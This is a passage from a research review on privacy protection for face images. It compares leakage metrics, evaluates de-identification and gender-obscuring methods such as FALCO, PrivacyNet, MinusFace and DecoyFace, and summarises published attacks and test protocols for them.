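| PSNR | 0.56 | 78% | 0.47 |
| MSE | 0.55 | 78% | 0.43 |
| SSIM | 0.53 | 76% | 0.29 |
| LPIPS | 0.45 | 73% | 0.40 |
| FID | 0.10 | 55% | 0.56 |
| SemSim | 0.69 | 85% | 0.71 |

FID compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures without matching each reconstruction to its original, which may be why it did badly on faces. Someone using SSIM to choose the more private of two classifiers would disagree with the annotators roughly a quarter of the time on CelebA and a third of the time on CIFAR-100.

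Sun and colleagues propose SemSim as the replacement. They trained a neural network on sets of three images, each containing an original, a reconstruction that annotators judged recognisable and one they judged unrecognisable. Training moves the features of the recognisable reconstruction closer to those of the original and moves the features of the unrecognisable one further away. The score for a new reconstruction is the distance between its features and those of the original, so a small distance means a high risk. For the CelebA test, they trained the network only on judgements about the other four collections.

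On CelebA, SemSim ranked 77 of the 91 pairs of classifiers in the same order as the annotators did, compared with 71 for PSNR. With so few classifiers, that difference could be due to chance, but SemSim also matched human judgments more closely than every other score on each of the other four datasets.

These correlations describe rankings of classifiers, so they don't measure how often SemSim is right about a single picture, which someone deciding whether to publish a particular blurred photograph would need to know. The CelebA annotators could also see the original, so their task was verification. Recognising someone without a photograph for comparison is a different task that depends on whether the viewer knows the person.

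Sun and colleagues briefly tried using an ordinary classifier to measure leakage. Reconstructions that it can still classify correctly presumably reveal something. On CIFAR-100, a classifier with 82% accuracy on normal pictures reached a τ of 0.70, nearly as high as SemSim's, while one with 65% accuracy reached only 0.50. The equivalent for faces would be a face-matching program, and this result suggests that it should be an accurate one.

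Some later researchers have adopted SemSim. *Enabling Privacy-Aware AI-Based Ergonomic Analysis* (2025), which tested ways to disguise factory workers in videos of an assembly task, preferred SemSim to SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS because it is closer to human judgement. SSIM is still common, and reporting it with an identification score can make up for some of its faults.

### Faces reconstructed from positions

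Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) did this in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, and the two scores sometimes led to very different conclusions. They studied networks split between a phone and a server. To save bandwidth, the phone sends only the largest 5% of its internal features. The server needs each feature's value and its position in the full list. For the FaceScrub pictures in the study, the list has 4,608 entries, so the phone sends about 230 values and their positions.

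The positions depend on the picture, although engineers usually treat them as harmless bookkeeping. Each position stands for a learned pattern in a particular part of the image, perhaps an edge near the left eye, and a position in the top 5% means that pattern was strong there. Encoding the positions alone takes at most *H*₂(0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits per entry, or about 165 bytes for a face.

To find out which part of the message leaks, Hoefler and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct the 48 by 48 pixel picture from the positions alone, then did the same for other versions of the message. In one version they moved the values to random positions, and in another they kept only the positions but shuffled them in blocks. They trained the decoder on other FaceScrub pictures, as an attacker with similar data could. FaceNet, a recognition network, then compared each reconstruction with a gallery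 of 211 people. The gallery held one picture of each person, never the photograph being reconstructed.

| What the attacker receives | SSIM | Rank-1 | Rank-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.840 | 38.4% | 63.5% |
| Largest 5%, values and positions | 0.754 | 24.9% | 51.3% |
| Positions only | 0.751 | 24.5% | 49.5% |
| Positions shuffled in blocks | 0.501 | 1.1% | 12.0% |
| Values at random positions | 0.290 | 1.1% | 11.6% |
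| Random positions | 0.276 | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| Chance | – | 0.47% | 2.4% |

Removing the values made almost no difference, but moving them to random positions destroyed most of the information the attacker could use. A system that encrypted the values but sent the positions unencrypted would therefore protect very little.

SSIM is a poor measure of identity leakage. With shuffled positions, SSIM was 0.501, high enough to suggest that much of the picture survived, but the right person came first for only 1.1% of the queries. Every FaceScrub picture in the test was a cropped and aligned face, so a generic face already resembles the original in layout. Random positions, which contain no information about the picture, still gave an SSIM of 0.276, so the baseline for these images is nearer 0.28 than 0.

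The rank-1 score also leaves out queries where the right person ranks just below first. With the shuffled positions, the right person was among the first five for 12.0% of the queries, about five times the chance level. An attacker could combine such a shortlist with other clues, such as where the photograph was taken.

The decoder might have memorised faces during training and reproduced them instead of reconstructing the picture. Hoefler and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a decoder trained on 60% of the people and a gallery drawn from the other 40%. Positions alone still gave a rank-1 score of 20.8%, about 44 times the chance level, and a rank-5 score of 45.3%, so memorised faces can explain only a small part of the original result. However, the split network had been trained to identify all 526 people in the collection, including those in the gallery. The positions might reveal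 less about someone that network had never seen.

The server's own task was to name the person, and its accuracy suggests that reconstructing a picture first may lose information. The server got 63.0% of the names right from positions alone and 50.8% from the shuffled positions, even though reconstructions from the shuffled positions matched hardly anyone. Song and Shmatikov's attack on a gender classifier also identified people from features without making a picture. But the server also got 18.0% of the names right from random positions, although guessing would succeed only about 0.2% of the time. The reason is unclear, so its other scores may be too high as well.

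The measured leakage depended as much on the choice of attack as on the choice of score. Hoefler and colleagues also tried an attack that needs no example pictures, which starts from a plain grey image with random noise and adjusts it until the phone's network produces similar features. With positions alone, this attack reached an SSIM of only 0.076 on FaceScrub, and the results were too poor for FaceNet to use. A company that tested its system only this way would wrongly conclude that the positions were safe. On a collection of small pictures of animals and objects, a decoder trained on just 100 examples reached an SSIM of 0.173, compared with 0.059 for this attack.

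On the same dataset, positions alone leaked almost as much as positions and values together across four networks and four split points. Keeping 2% of the features instead of 5% reduced the SSIM from 0.428 to 0.349. These extra tests measured only fidelity, so the evidence about identity comes from one network and very small images of celebrities.

The leak is hard to close without losing the benefit of sending less data. Choosing random positions for each picture makes the message nearly useless to the server. Using the same positions for every picture removes the information in the positions, but the values again reveal something about the picture.

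### Recognition by people and by machines

FaceNet can only recognise people whose pictures are in its gallery, but a colleague may recognise a worker in a blurred video by their posture or jacket. The pixelization study acknowledges that its protection does not rule out recognition from body outlines, which its test with ArcFace did not cover.

Familiarity can help people recognise faces better than machines do. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which paid online workers recognised people in videos better than computers did, partly because they already knew some of the celebrities. The workers' country of origin also mattered. Programs had meanwhile overtaken people on LFW's pairs of still photographs.

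People are at a disadvantage when searching for a stranger. An earlier version of the same benchmark paper, *MegaFace*, estimated that with 10,000 other faces in the gallery, people would rank the right person first 23.9% of the time and in the top ten 91.1% of the time. A program can search a million photographs in seconds to name a passer-by, which no one would do by hand.

Machines may also recognise pictures that people cannot. Deng, Lu and Duan (2025) use this difference in *InfoDecom*, a protection for split networks that treats visual recognisability as the private information. Its first step removes the broad areas of light and dark on which human vision mainly relies. The fine texture that remains means little to a person but is enough for a network to classify the picture. They cite earlier work in which face recognition remained accurate after many such components were removed.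 Human judges might therefore approve a picture that a face-matching program can still identify, just as they might approve a template that looks like noise.

Conversely, a program that has never been trained on a particular kind of distortion may fail on a coarse mosaic that a friend of the person would recognise from across the room. Sometimes a program finds the right person, but with a score too low to be useful on its own. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first with a similarity score so low that a human had to decide whether the match was real.

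When people and machines disagree, the picture is re-identifiable if either succeeds, since an attacker can use whichever works. Which test matters more depends on who is likely to see the picture. The factory workers in the ergonomics study have more to fear from colleagues than from a stranger with a gallery of faces. SemSim was trained on judgments from annotators who did not know the workers, so colleagues may still recognise them even when the score is reassuring.

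## Why hiding identity and hiding gender are different

Knowing who is in a picture usually reveals their gender, but knowing only their gender leaves many possible identities. An attacker who learns that a CelebA picture shows a woman still has roughly 6,000 celebrities to choose from, while one who learns that it shows Jennifer Lopez can tell her gender without a classifier. This asymmetry depends on how much information each fact contains and what the attacker can look up.

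### One bit against thirteen

Identifying one person among *N* equally likely candidates takes log₂ *N* bits of information, or 13.3 bits for CelebA's 10,177 people. A label with two values contains at most 1 bit, and CelebA's gender label contains 0.98. Learning someone's gender therefore leaves about 12.3 bits of uncertainty about who they are.

The same point holds for guesses. Suppose a collection has *m* men and *w* women, and an attacker who knows the gender names a random person of that gender. The attacker is right with probability

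(*m*/*N*)(1/*m*) + (*w*/*N*)(1/*w*) = 2/*N*.

Knowing a person's gender doubles the chance of guessing who they are, whatever the share of men in the dataset. In CelebA, the chance rises from about 0.01% to 0.02%.

How much gender narrows the search depends on the group. In LFW, learning that the person is a man leaves 4,272 of 5,749 candidates, while learning that the person is a woman leaves 1,477. In a team of nine men and one woman, knowing that a picture shows a woman is enough to identify her.

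Gender also reveals more about identity when combined with other traits. *StyleID* (2022), a paper on replacing faces in pictures, warns that attackers may re-identify someone from a set of facial traits. Twenty independent yes/no traits, each true of half the people, would single out about 99% of the people in CelebA. The dataset's 40 labels are less revealing than that because many overlap (most people with lipstick are women) and others, such as "Smiling", change from one photograph to the next.

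### When knowing the person does not settle the gender

The other premise does not always hold, because a person may not have one fixed gender label, and the attacker may not be able to look it up.

Labels can differ between photographs of the same person. In Liu and Guo's test, a classifier's answer for about 3.5% of a typical celebrity's images differed from its answer for the rest. If the stored labels varied that much, someone who knew the name would have at most *H*₂(0.035) = 0.22 bits of uncertainty, on average, about the label on a particular image. The name would therefore provide at least 0.76 of the 0.98 bits. For a celebrity who transitioned, an attacker might need the date of the photograph as well as the name to infer the label.

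The attacker may also have nothing on record about the person. Suppose a shop stores a template of each visitor's face and finds that today's visitor also came last Tuesday. The match reveals only that the same person came twice. If the shop also kept Tuesday's photograph, an employee could guess the visitor's gender from it.

One of the methods *FaceLinkGen* tested, PerceptFace, changes a photograph so that friends still recognise the person but face recognition programs should not. An ordinary face recognition program searched 107,676 pictures for another picture of the same person. The program succeeded for only 3.6% of people when PerceptFace had altered one of the two pictures, but for 91.7% when PerceptFace had altered both. PerceptFace evidently changes a person's features in much the same way each time, which gives them a consistent false identity that a program can follow from picture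 to picture without connecting it to a name.

### The limit on separating them

If each person's label is fixed, no protection can both preserve identity and remove the label completely. *TEMPER* gives a short proof. Let *Y* be the person, *C* the gender label and *R* the released data.

1. Suppose *R* is enough to determine *Y*.
2. *Y* determines *C*, so *R* determines *C* too. No uncertainty about the label remains, and *H*(*C*|*R*) = 0.
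3. If *R* were independent of *C*, seeing *R* would leave the uncertainty unchanged, so *H*(*C*|*R*) would equal *H*(*C*). That is more than zero in any group with both labels.
4. *R* therefore cannot be independent of *C*.

A similar limit holds when identification is imperfect, as it always is in practice. An attacker who names the right person with probability *q*, and then looks up that person's label, gets the gender right with probability at least *q*. If the data were independent of gender, no attacker could beat the majority-class baseline, so *q* could not exceed it either. If an attacker can name 90% of the people in CelebA from the data, the data must therefore also reveal gender to anyone who has a list of the celebrities' genders.

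Data can partly identify a person while hiding their gender. If 10,000 people are sorted into pairs of one man and one woman, releasing only a person's pair number narrows the search to two people. An attacker can then name the right person half the time, but can guess their gender no better than chance. The pair number withholds only 1 of the 13.3 bits needed to identify one person among 10,000.

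The face embeddings closest to a woman's mostly belong to other women, so a shortlist from a face-matching program will often reveal her gender even if she isn't on it.

### Why matching can survive when gender is hidden from strangers

A gym could give each member a random card number that stays the same on every visit, so it can recognise every member. An outsider who has the numbers and genders of 500 members still can't predict the 501st member's gender from their number, because the numbers are unrelated to gender. Someone who has that member's entry can look up the gender there.

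A protected face template can hide gender and still allow recognition. To recognise people, a system needs two templates of the same person to be similar, but it doesn't need women's templates to share any features. An attacker inferring the gender of someone they have never seen relies on such shared features, because their classifier has to apply what it learned from other people's templates.

Face templates can't be as random as card numbers, however. A recognition network has to produce similar templates from different photographs of the same person, even someone it wasn't trained on, so a template must depend on what the face looks like. Many facial features differ on average between men and women, and removing them makes people harder to tell apart. *TEMPER* showed that useful matching is still possible, keeping a true match rate of 82.4% while holding attackers' balanced accuracy on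 gender to 52.5% or less. The attackers in that test had no templates of the test subjects. An attacker who had another template of the same person, labelled with their gender, could have inferred the gender by matching the two.

### Four combinations

A protection can hide identity, gender, both or neither, and there are examples of each. *Attribute-preserving Face Dataset Anonymization via Latent Code Optimization* (Barattin, Tzelepis and colleagues, 2023) presents FALCO, which gives each person in a picture a new face but keeps the original attributes. *Enhancing Gender Privacy with Photo-Realistic Fusion of Disentangled Spatial Segments* (Rot, Križaj and colleagues) compares two programs, PrivacyNet and PriDSS, that obscure gender but still allow the person to be matched. *Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition Using Trainable Feature Subtraction* (Mi, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) introduces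 MinusFace, which turns a face into an image that people cannot make sense of but that still works for face recognition. One of its intermediate steps produces an almost blank image, from which a recognition network could learn very little.

| Combination | Example | Identity | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity hidden, gender kept | FALCO | A face matcher finds the right person for 0.2–0.4% of pictures | Kept by design |
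| Gender obscured, matching kept | PrivacyNet | Matching errors of 0.7% | AUC falls from 0.981 to 0.54 |
| Gender obscured, matching kept | PriDSS | Matching errors of 6.8% | AUC falls from 0.981 to 0.59 |
| Both leak | MinusFace | Regenerated faces pass two commercial matchers in 98.0% and 99.4% of cases | 92.52% accuracy, against 94.29% from ordinary photographs |
| Both hidden, little use left | Blank image inside MinusFace | 51–55% of pairs right, against 50% for guessing | Not measured |

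### New faces with the old gender

People who share face pictures for research often want to remove identities but keep everything else, including the expressions and ages that researchers may study. FALCO uses an image generator, a program that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. It finds numbers that reproduce the original picture and keeps those that control the pose, colours and background. It adjusts the rest to make the new face differ from the original on a face recognition network, while keeping the two faces' general features similar on a second network trained on captioned pictures.

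Other methods preserve gender more directly. *Controllable Localized Face Anonymization Via Diffusion Inpainting* (2025) divided its test pictures into men and women and gave each person a computer-generated face of the same gender. *StyleID* can correct a replacement face's gender when it comes out wrong. A gender classifier should be about as accurate on these pictures as on the originals, which isn't a failure because the methods are meant only to hide identity.

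In *Invisible-Face*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether hiding identity also protects other attributes. They ran eight recent de-identification methods and counted a success only if classifiers misread all of the tested attributes in a picture. Every method succeeded in fewer than 3% of cases. A picture with the wrong gender and age but the right race counts as a failure, so the result doesn't show how often classifiers still read gender correctly. In a later test, four face-editing methods made classifiers misread gender, age and race together in more than 90% of pictures on average. That is surprisingly high, because a replacement face chosen without regard to gender should have the original gender about half the time.

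Hiding the face may not hide the person. *Latent Diffusion Models for Attribute-Preserving Image Anonymization* (2024) compared several methods, including its own CAMOUFLaGE, using one test that looked only at the face and another that used CLIP, a general image model, to match the whole picture.

| People re-identified | Face only, CelebA-HQ | Whole picture, CelebA-HQ | Whole picture, LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
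| FALCO | 0.2–0.4% | 10.9% | 4.8% |
| DP2 | 0.8% | 30.6% | 81% |
| CAMOUFLaGE-Base | 1.8–1.9% | 8.7% | 40% |
| CAMOUFLaGE-Light | 1.8–1.9% | 18% | 66.8% |

DP2 replaces only the face, so the clothes and background still match the original picture. FALCO does better on LFW because it suppresses the background. Against anyone who has the original pictures, DP2 is less safe than CAMOUFLaGE, even though its face-only scores are better.

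Some methods try to hide identity only from machines. PerceptFace and three similar methods in *FaceLinkGen* keep the person recognisable to friends, so they also leave the apparent gender unchanged. When matching an altered picture to an ordinary one, a standard program found the right person in at most 3.6% of searches. After training on examples of altered pictures, it succeeded in 48.4% to 89.6%, depending on the method. Its earlier scores were low because it had not been trained on the alterations.

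### Obscured gender on a matchable face

A company might want its door system to recognise employees without recording their gender. *Semi-Adversarial Networks* describes one way of doing this for stored photographs. The researchers averaged 65,160 pictures of men and 92,190 of women from CelebA into a typical male face and a typical female face. Their program redraws each photograph and blends in the typical face of the opposite gender. Training penalises the program when a gender classifier still classifies the redrawn picture correctly, and also when redrawing changes the embedding that a face recognition network produces for the person.

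The researchers report that the redrawn pictures still worked for face recognition but not for gender classification.

One weakness of the design is that the trace it adds depends on the person's true gender, since men always get a trace of the average woman and women a trace of the average man. An attacker with some labelled redrawn pictures might learn to detect the trace, or might just reverse the answers of a classifier that the program reliably fools. The researchers also made a version that blends the same neutral face into every picture, which avoids this problem, but they did not train that version to fool the classifier.

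A program trained to fool one gender classifier may not fool another. *Gender Privacy* therefore generates several versions of each picture, aiming for at least one that fools any given classifier. Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross (2019), in *FlowSAN*, combine several such programs so that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others. *Anonymizing k-Facial Attributes via Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) instead makes small, hard-to-see changes to the pixels, and reports almost no effect on face verification in a cropped version of LFW.

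Small changes of this kind fool classifiers but not people. Yang and colleagues accept this in Invisible-Face, their program for photographs on social media. Users want friends to see them as they are, so the program is meant only to stop automated collection of their gender, age and race.

PriDSS tries to obscure gender for people as well. It keeps the eyes, nose, mouth, hair and background of the original and takes the rest, such as the smoothness of the skin or a beard, from a generated face of the opposite gender. It makes several candidates for each picture and scores each one by

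|2*P* − 1| − *s*,

where *P* is a gender classifier's probability that the face is male and *s* is the face's similarity to the original according to a recognition network. The first term is zero when the classifier is undecided. The program keeps the candidate with the lowest score, so it prefers a face of uncertain gender that still resembles the original person.

Rot and colleagues tested PriDSS and PrivacyNet on 2,000 generated faces, half male and half female. The matching errors in the table of combinations are equal error rates, measured at the threshold where the program rejects same-person pairs as often as it accepts different-person pairs. Three standard ways of cleaning up the altered pictures barely helped the gender classifier, whose AUC never rose above 0.55 for PrivacyNet or about 0.60 for PriDSS.

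The matching test was easy, however, because it compared each altered picture with its own original, which had the same pose and lighting. The faces did not belong to real people, so there were no second photographs to use. The gender classifier was ready-made and had not been trained on altered pictures. It is also uncertain whether people could still tell the gender, because the only evidence is a few example images.

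Even if these programs work as intended, they can't hide gender from someone who has another picture of the person. By design, the altered picture still matches the unaltered one, which shows the person's gender. People with public photographs under their own name would get little protection from an attacker who can search for them.

### Data that look like noise

Phones and door cameras often send face images to a company's server for recognition. PartialFace and MinusFace change the image before it leaves the device so that neither an eavesdropper nor the company sees the face. Like InfoDecom, both keep the fine detail that recognition networks can use and people mostly overlook.

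*Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition Using Random Frequency Components* (Mi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes PartialFace, which splits an image into 64 layers, from coarse to fine, and discards the ten strongest. Those ten contain at least 95% of what people can see. PartialFace sends nine of the remaining 54 layers in a random order and chooses a different set for different images. MinusFace instead trains a network to redraw the face as accurately as possible and subtracts the redrawn version from the original. The difference is almost blank as an ordinary image, but a more detailed form with 192 layers still contains information about identity. MinusFace shuffles these layers at random before turning them back into an image.

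Networks trained on the protected images got 99.80% of the LFW pairs right with PartialFace and 99.78% with MinusFace, compared with 99.77% for ordinary photographs. The protected images therefore contain nearly all the identity information that the LFW test can detect. The designers' privacy claims were instead about whether anyone could see or reconstruct the face.

Mi and colleagues tested PartialFace and MinusFace by training a network to turn protected images back into photographs. The photographs recovered from PartialFace were blurry, and a face-matching program using them judged 65.35% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers reported that MinusFace "completely nullifies" the best recovery attacks. They supported this with example pictures and low SSIM and PSNR scores, which measure image similarity rather than whether the person is recognizable.

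MinusFace did less well in later tests. Ren, He and colleagues (2026) attacked it in *DecoyFace* with their own reconstruction network, which produced a detectable face for 87% of the LFW pictures. Of those faces, 83.61% matched the right person.

Their alternative, DecoyFace, protects the internal features that a phone sends to a server. It finds the part most important for reconstructing the face and replaces it with the same part from another person, the decoy. It divides the rest into 16 groups, keeps three from the real person and fills the others with features from strangers. The server can identify which part to ignore. An eavesdropper who reconstructs the picture should see a convincing photograph of the wrong person and may not realise that anything is protected. In the designers' tests, reconstructed faces matched the real person in 2.93% of cases with one type of attack and 0.74%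 with another, while recognition accuracy on LFW stayed at 99.77%.

*FaceLinkGen* tested all three systems with an attacker that recovers an ordinary face embedding from the protected data. The attacker then uses an image generator to draw a new picture of the person, rather than trying to reconstruct the original photograph. The researchers used two commercial face-matching services, Face++ and Amazon, to check whether the new picture and the original showed the same person. They also trained a classifier to infer gender and race directly from protected data, using labels from FairFace, a collection designed to be balanced by gender, race and age.

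| *FaceLinkGen*'s results | MinusFace | PartialFace | DecoyFace | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New face accepted by Face++ | 98.0% | 99.4% | 81.0% | – |
| New face accepted by Amazon | 99.4% | 99.6% | 74.9% | – |
| Accepted by Amazon as matching a different photograph of the person | 78.4% | 89.0% | 41.9% | 92.6% |
| Gender accuracy | 92.52% | 93.49% | 89.39% | 94.29% |
| Race accuracy, seven groups | 64.97% | 68.64% | 62.20% | 71.28% |

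If guessing gets half of the genders right, the attacker kept 96% of its advantage over guessing when MinusFace protected the images, 98% with PartialFace and 89% with DecoyFace. The protected data were almost as informative about gender as photographs.

For identity, the first two rows compare each new face with the photograph from which the protected data came. Comparing it with a different photograph of the same person is a harder and more realistic test. In that test, the attacker's success rate against DecoyFace was less than half the 92.6% possible without protection. On 200 computer-generated faces, which differ from the attacker's training pictures, Face++ accepted at least 98% of the new faces for MinusFace and PartialFace but only 66% for DecoyFace. DecoyFace therefore hides some identity information, though far less than its designers reported. The researchers had to rebuild it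 because its code was not public, but their version closely reproduced the original privacy results, with 2.61% of reconstructions matching the real person.

The designers' tests had failed for different reasons. For MinusFace and PartialFace, the kind of attack was adequate, but the attacking network was badly trained. The commercial services accepted none of the faces reconstructed from MinusFace with the original training method, but acceptance reached 99.8% when the same kind of network was trained with a better one. For DecoyFace, even the improved reconstruction produced the decoy, as intended, and Face++ accepted only 1.4% of the results. The data still contained the real person's identity because the server needed it, but to find it, an attacker had to look for identity instead of reconstructing the picture.

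None of the three systems tries to hide gender from a party that can recognise the face. Even if the image looks noisy, that party can still infer gender, because an embedding recovered from the image encodes gender just as any other embedding does.

### Hiding both

Hiding both identity and gender is easy if the data need not be useful. The almost blank image inside MinusFace is an extreme example. Recognition networks that Mi and colleagues trained on it got between 51.20% and 54.71% of pairs right on three test collections, close to guessing. They did not test gender on it, but an image that keeps so little of the face can't reveal much.

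Barattin and colleagues make the same criticism of blurring and pixelation, which remove identity only by also removing expression, pose and skin tone. Even then, a neural network can often undo them. Another older method, k-Same, replaces each face with the average of the *k* most similar faces in the collection. According to Barattin and colleagues, this protects identity very well but makes the pictures useless for programs that need to find faces, follow them or read their attributes.

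Accuracy on LFW can stay high even when a protection method makes face images much less useful for recognition. In tests by Mi and colleagues, accuracy on LFW pairs was still 98.41% with PEEP, a method that adds random noise to face images. On IJB-B, a harder collection, PEEP reduced the true match rate at a false match rate of 0.01% from 94.13% to 5.82%.

Encryption offers a way around the trade-off. An attacker without the key can't infer identity or gender from encrypted templates, and some forms of encryption let a server compare templates without decrypting them. Mi and colleagues dismiss most such methods as slow and computationally demanding. *FaceLinkGen* recommends reconsidering them and cites an earlier system that took 2.83 milliseconds per comparison. Encryption doesn't contradict the proof about separating identity and gender, which applies to whatever data the attacker can use.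 Anyone who obtains both the key and the encrypted templates can recover identity and gender.

### Inferring one score from the other

If an attacker knows every candidate's gender and correctly identifies 90% of the people, they can also get the gender right for at least 90%. But low identification accuracy doesn't limit how accurately an attacker can infer gender. FALCO, for example, reduces face matching to below 1% and deliberately leaves gender visible.

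A low gender score would imply a limit on identification only if the gender attacker had labelled pictures of the people in the test. Subject-disjoint tests exclude that attacker, so a low gender score there does not show how much identity has leaked. For example, PrivacyNet reduces a gender classifier to near-chance accuracy on pictures that a face matcher still links to the originals with an error rate below 1%.

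### Whether identity is the only leak that matters

One could still object that only identity leakage is worth measuring, because most people already show their gender in public. An attacker who knows someone's name can look up their gender, and without a name, the attacker can't link a gender to a particular person.

The objection is largely right for celebrities. Their gender is public, so an attacker who has the name learns nothing more from a gender classifier. The objection is also right that a system with high identity leakage has a serious problem whatever its gender score.

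A system can act on someone's gender without identifying them. The Berlin ticket machines set a price from a person's face without needing a name. Yang and colleagues describe how advertisers and political campaigns could use attributes inferred from photographs to choose whom to target on social media, where they need only an account to reach someone. A program can record gender for millions of accounts, unlike a passer-by who notices one stranger's gender and forgets it. Measuring only identity leakage would give a perfect score to a method that replaced every face but still revealed gender.

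Gender can also complete a partial identification. If blurred office footage narrows a person down to two colleagues, a man and a woman, an attacker who learns the person's gender knows who it is, even though that single bit is too little to identify anyone among the 10,177 celebrities in CelebA.

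## How to test a claim that gender has been removed

PrivacyNet and PriDSS reduced a gender classifier's accuracy to near chance, but nobody had trained that classifier on altered pictures, so its failure is weak evidence that a better-prepared attacker would also fail. Every claim that a protection has removed gender has the same problem, because one attacker's failure doesn't rule out another's success. An attack can only prove that the data still reveal gender, which it does when the attacker beats chance.

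In *TEMPER*, Öztürk and colleagues derive this asymmetry from the penalty that classifiers minimise in training. For each face, the penalty is −log₂ *q*, where *q* is the probability that the attacker gave to the correct label. Over many faces,

average penalty = *H*(*C*|*R*) + *D*.

*H*(*C*|*R*) is again the uncertainty about gender that remains after seeing the released data. *D* is never negative and measures how far this attacker's probabilities are from the best ones that the data allow. A tester can measure only the sum of the two.

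An attacker that ignores CelebA's photographs and always gives "female" a probability of 58.3% gets the same average penalty, 0.98 bits, on blank images as on the originals. When the images are blank, all of that penalty is real uncertainty about gender. But Liu and colleagues' classifier is 98% accurate on the original photographs, so at most 0.14 bits of uncertainty remain there, and at least 0.84 bits of the penalty come from the attacker's failure to use the photographs.

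### An attacker who knows the system

In *Privacy Evaluation Protocols for the Evaluation of Soft-Biometric Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Terhörst, Huber and colleagues (2020) criticise most earlier tests for assuming that the attacker knows little about the protection. They borrow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Their attacker has stolen the templates, knows which method protected them, and has a labelled collection of faces to train on.

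Their strict protocol keeps people apart at every stage:

1. Divide the people in a dataset into groups, with all images of a person in the same group.
2. Train the protection on some groups and tune its settings on others.
3. Apply the finished protection to the remaining groups, and divide those people again into three sets.
4. Train the attackers on one set, tune them on another and test them on the last.

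This takes a lot of data. In a looser version, the attackers are trained on protected templates of the same people used to train the protection. The protection may fit those people unusually well, so an attacker trained on their templates could do worse on other people's. If a protection needs no training, the tester skips step 2.

Terhörst and colleagues recommend training several standard kinds of classifier as attackers, each once on unprotected templates and once on protected ones. *FaceLinkGen* used the same kind of comparison to show that MinusFace hid very little information about gender.

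The tester then reports the balanced accuracy of the most successful attacker and the share of same-person pairs that the system wrongly rejects. The protocol suggests measuring these rejections at a false match rate of 0.1% or lower, following the European border agency Frontex.

The protocol also includes two single-number summaries, and both can mislead. The suppression rate is the fall in the attacker's accuracy divided by the original accuracy. A protection that reduces accuracy from 96% to 50%, the level of random guessing, scores only 0.48. A score near 1 would mean the attacker is wrong about nearly everybody, so the attacker could learn almost everyone's gender by reversing the answers.

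The other summary weighs privacy against recognition:

(*A*′ − *A*)/*A* − (*R*′ − *R*)/*R*,

where *A* and *A*′ are the attacker's error rates without and with the protection, and *R* and *R*′ are the recognition error rates. If the attacker's error doubles from 4% to 8% while the recognition error rises from 2% to 3%, the result is a respectable 0.5, although the attacker is still right about 92% of people.

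### Matching against labelled templates

Even several trained classifiers can miss a leak, as *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2021) showed with two protections, PFRNet and PE-MIU.

*Learning privacy enhancing face representations through feature disentanglement* (2020) introduced PFRNet, a neural network that splits an embedding into one code for identity and another for gender, and keeps only the identity code as the template. Its designers reported that it raised a gender classifier's error rate on LFW from 4.9% to 41.4%. PE-MIU, which needs no training, divides each embedding into blocks and shuffles them. The system puts the blocks back in matching order when it compares two templates. Its designers reported that PE-MIU lowered gender classification accuracy on LFW from 89.5% to 50.2%.

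The attacker runs a collection of photographs labelled by gender through the protection program, compares the stolen template with each result, and infers the gender from the closest matches, without training a classifier. None of the photographs needs to show the person whose template was stolen. In one version, the attacker averages the ten highest similarity scores against men and the ten highest against women, then picks the gender with the higher average.

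This works because face recognition networks tend to give higher similarity scores to two strangers of the same gender. The average difference is slight, but the highest scores between strangers come mostly from same-gender pairs. A protection that keeps recognition accurate also has to preserve high scores, including those between strangers who look alike, so the closest matches to a woman's protected template are still mostly women.

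Osorio-Roig and colleagues used different collections for the attacker's photographs and the stolen templates. These included Adience and ColorFeret, a set of portraits made for testing face recognition. They balanced the attacker's photographs by gender. The table compares the ten-and-ten version of the attack with the best of four ordinary classifiers.

| Protection | Attacker's photographs | Stolen templates | Best ordinary classifier | Matching |
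|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFRNet | LFW | Adience | 79.7% | 83.6% |
| PFRNet | Adience | LFW | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| PFRNet | Adience | CelebA | 63.2% | 81.4% |
| PFRNet | CelebA | Adience | 86.0% | 72.4% |
| PE-MIU | LFW | Adience | 64.1% | 90.4% |
| PE-MIU | LFW | ColorFeret | 70.9% | 87.0% |
| PE-MIU | Adience | LFW | 63.1% | 89.0% |
| PE-MIU | Adience | ColorFeret | 62.1% | 83.1% |
| PE-MIU | ColorFeret | LFW | 57.6% | 93.9% |
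| PE-MIU | ColorFeret | Adience | 59.2% | 87.8% |

The gap is largest for PE-MIU, probably because of the shuffling. A classifier learns what each position in the template means, and shuffling gives the same position a different meaning in every template. The matching attack uses the system's own comparison, which undoes the shuffling. Even with only the single closest match, the attack guessed gender correctly 85% of the time for PE-MIU and 75% for PFRNet, on average.

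Matching did worse than an ordinary classifier in one case, when the attacker used CelebA photographs against PFRNet. Matching reached 72% and the classifier reached 86%, so a tester who had used only matching would have missed the stronger attack. Osorio-Roig and colleagues attribute matching's weak result to an overlap between the people in the attacker's photographs and those in PFRNet's training data.

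Some kinds of encryption block the attack by hiding the similarity scores. Homomorphic encryption allows a server to compare templates without decrypting them, and the scores can't be read without the private key. Biometric cryptosystems release a digital key when the face matches and otherwise report only a failure, so the attacker learns something only from false matches.

### Testing many protections in the same way

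*TEMPER* compares ten earlier template protections with a new one, also called TEMPER. All transform embeddings from the same ArcFace network, which turns a face into 512 numbers. The researchers trained the protections on VGGFace2, which has 3.1 million labelled images of 8,631 people. They tested recognition on IJB-C, another collection of public figures, with 19,557 same-person comparisons and 15.6 million comparisons between different people. They tested gender inference on up to ten face crops for each of 3,527 people in IJB-C, after removing four people whose names also appeared in the training data.

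For every protection, they trained four families of attackers on protected VGGFace2 templates:

- a linear classifier;
- a neural network with four hidden layers;
- a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries between men and women;
- a nearest-neighbour attacker, which takes a vote among the 1, 11 or 51 most similar labelled templates and so resembles the matching attack.

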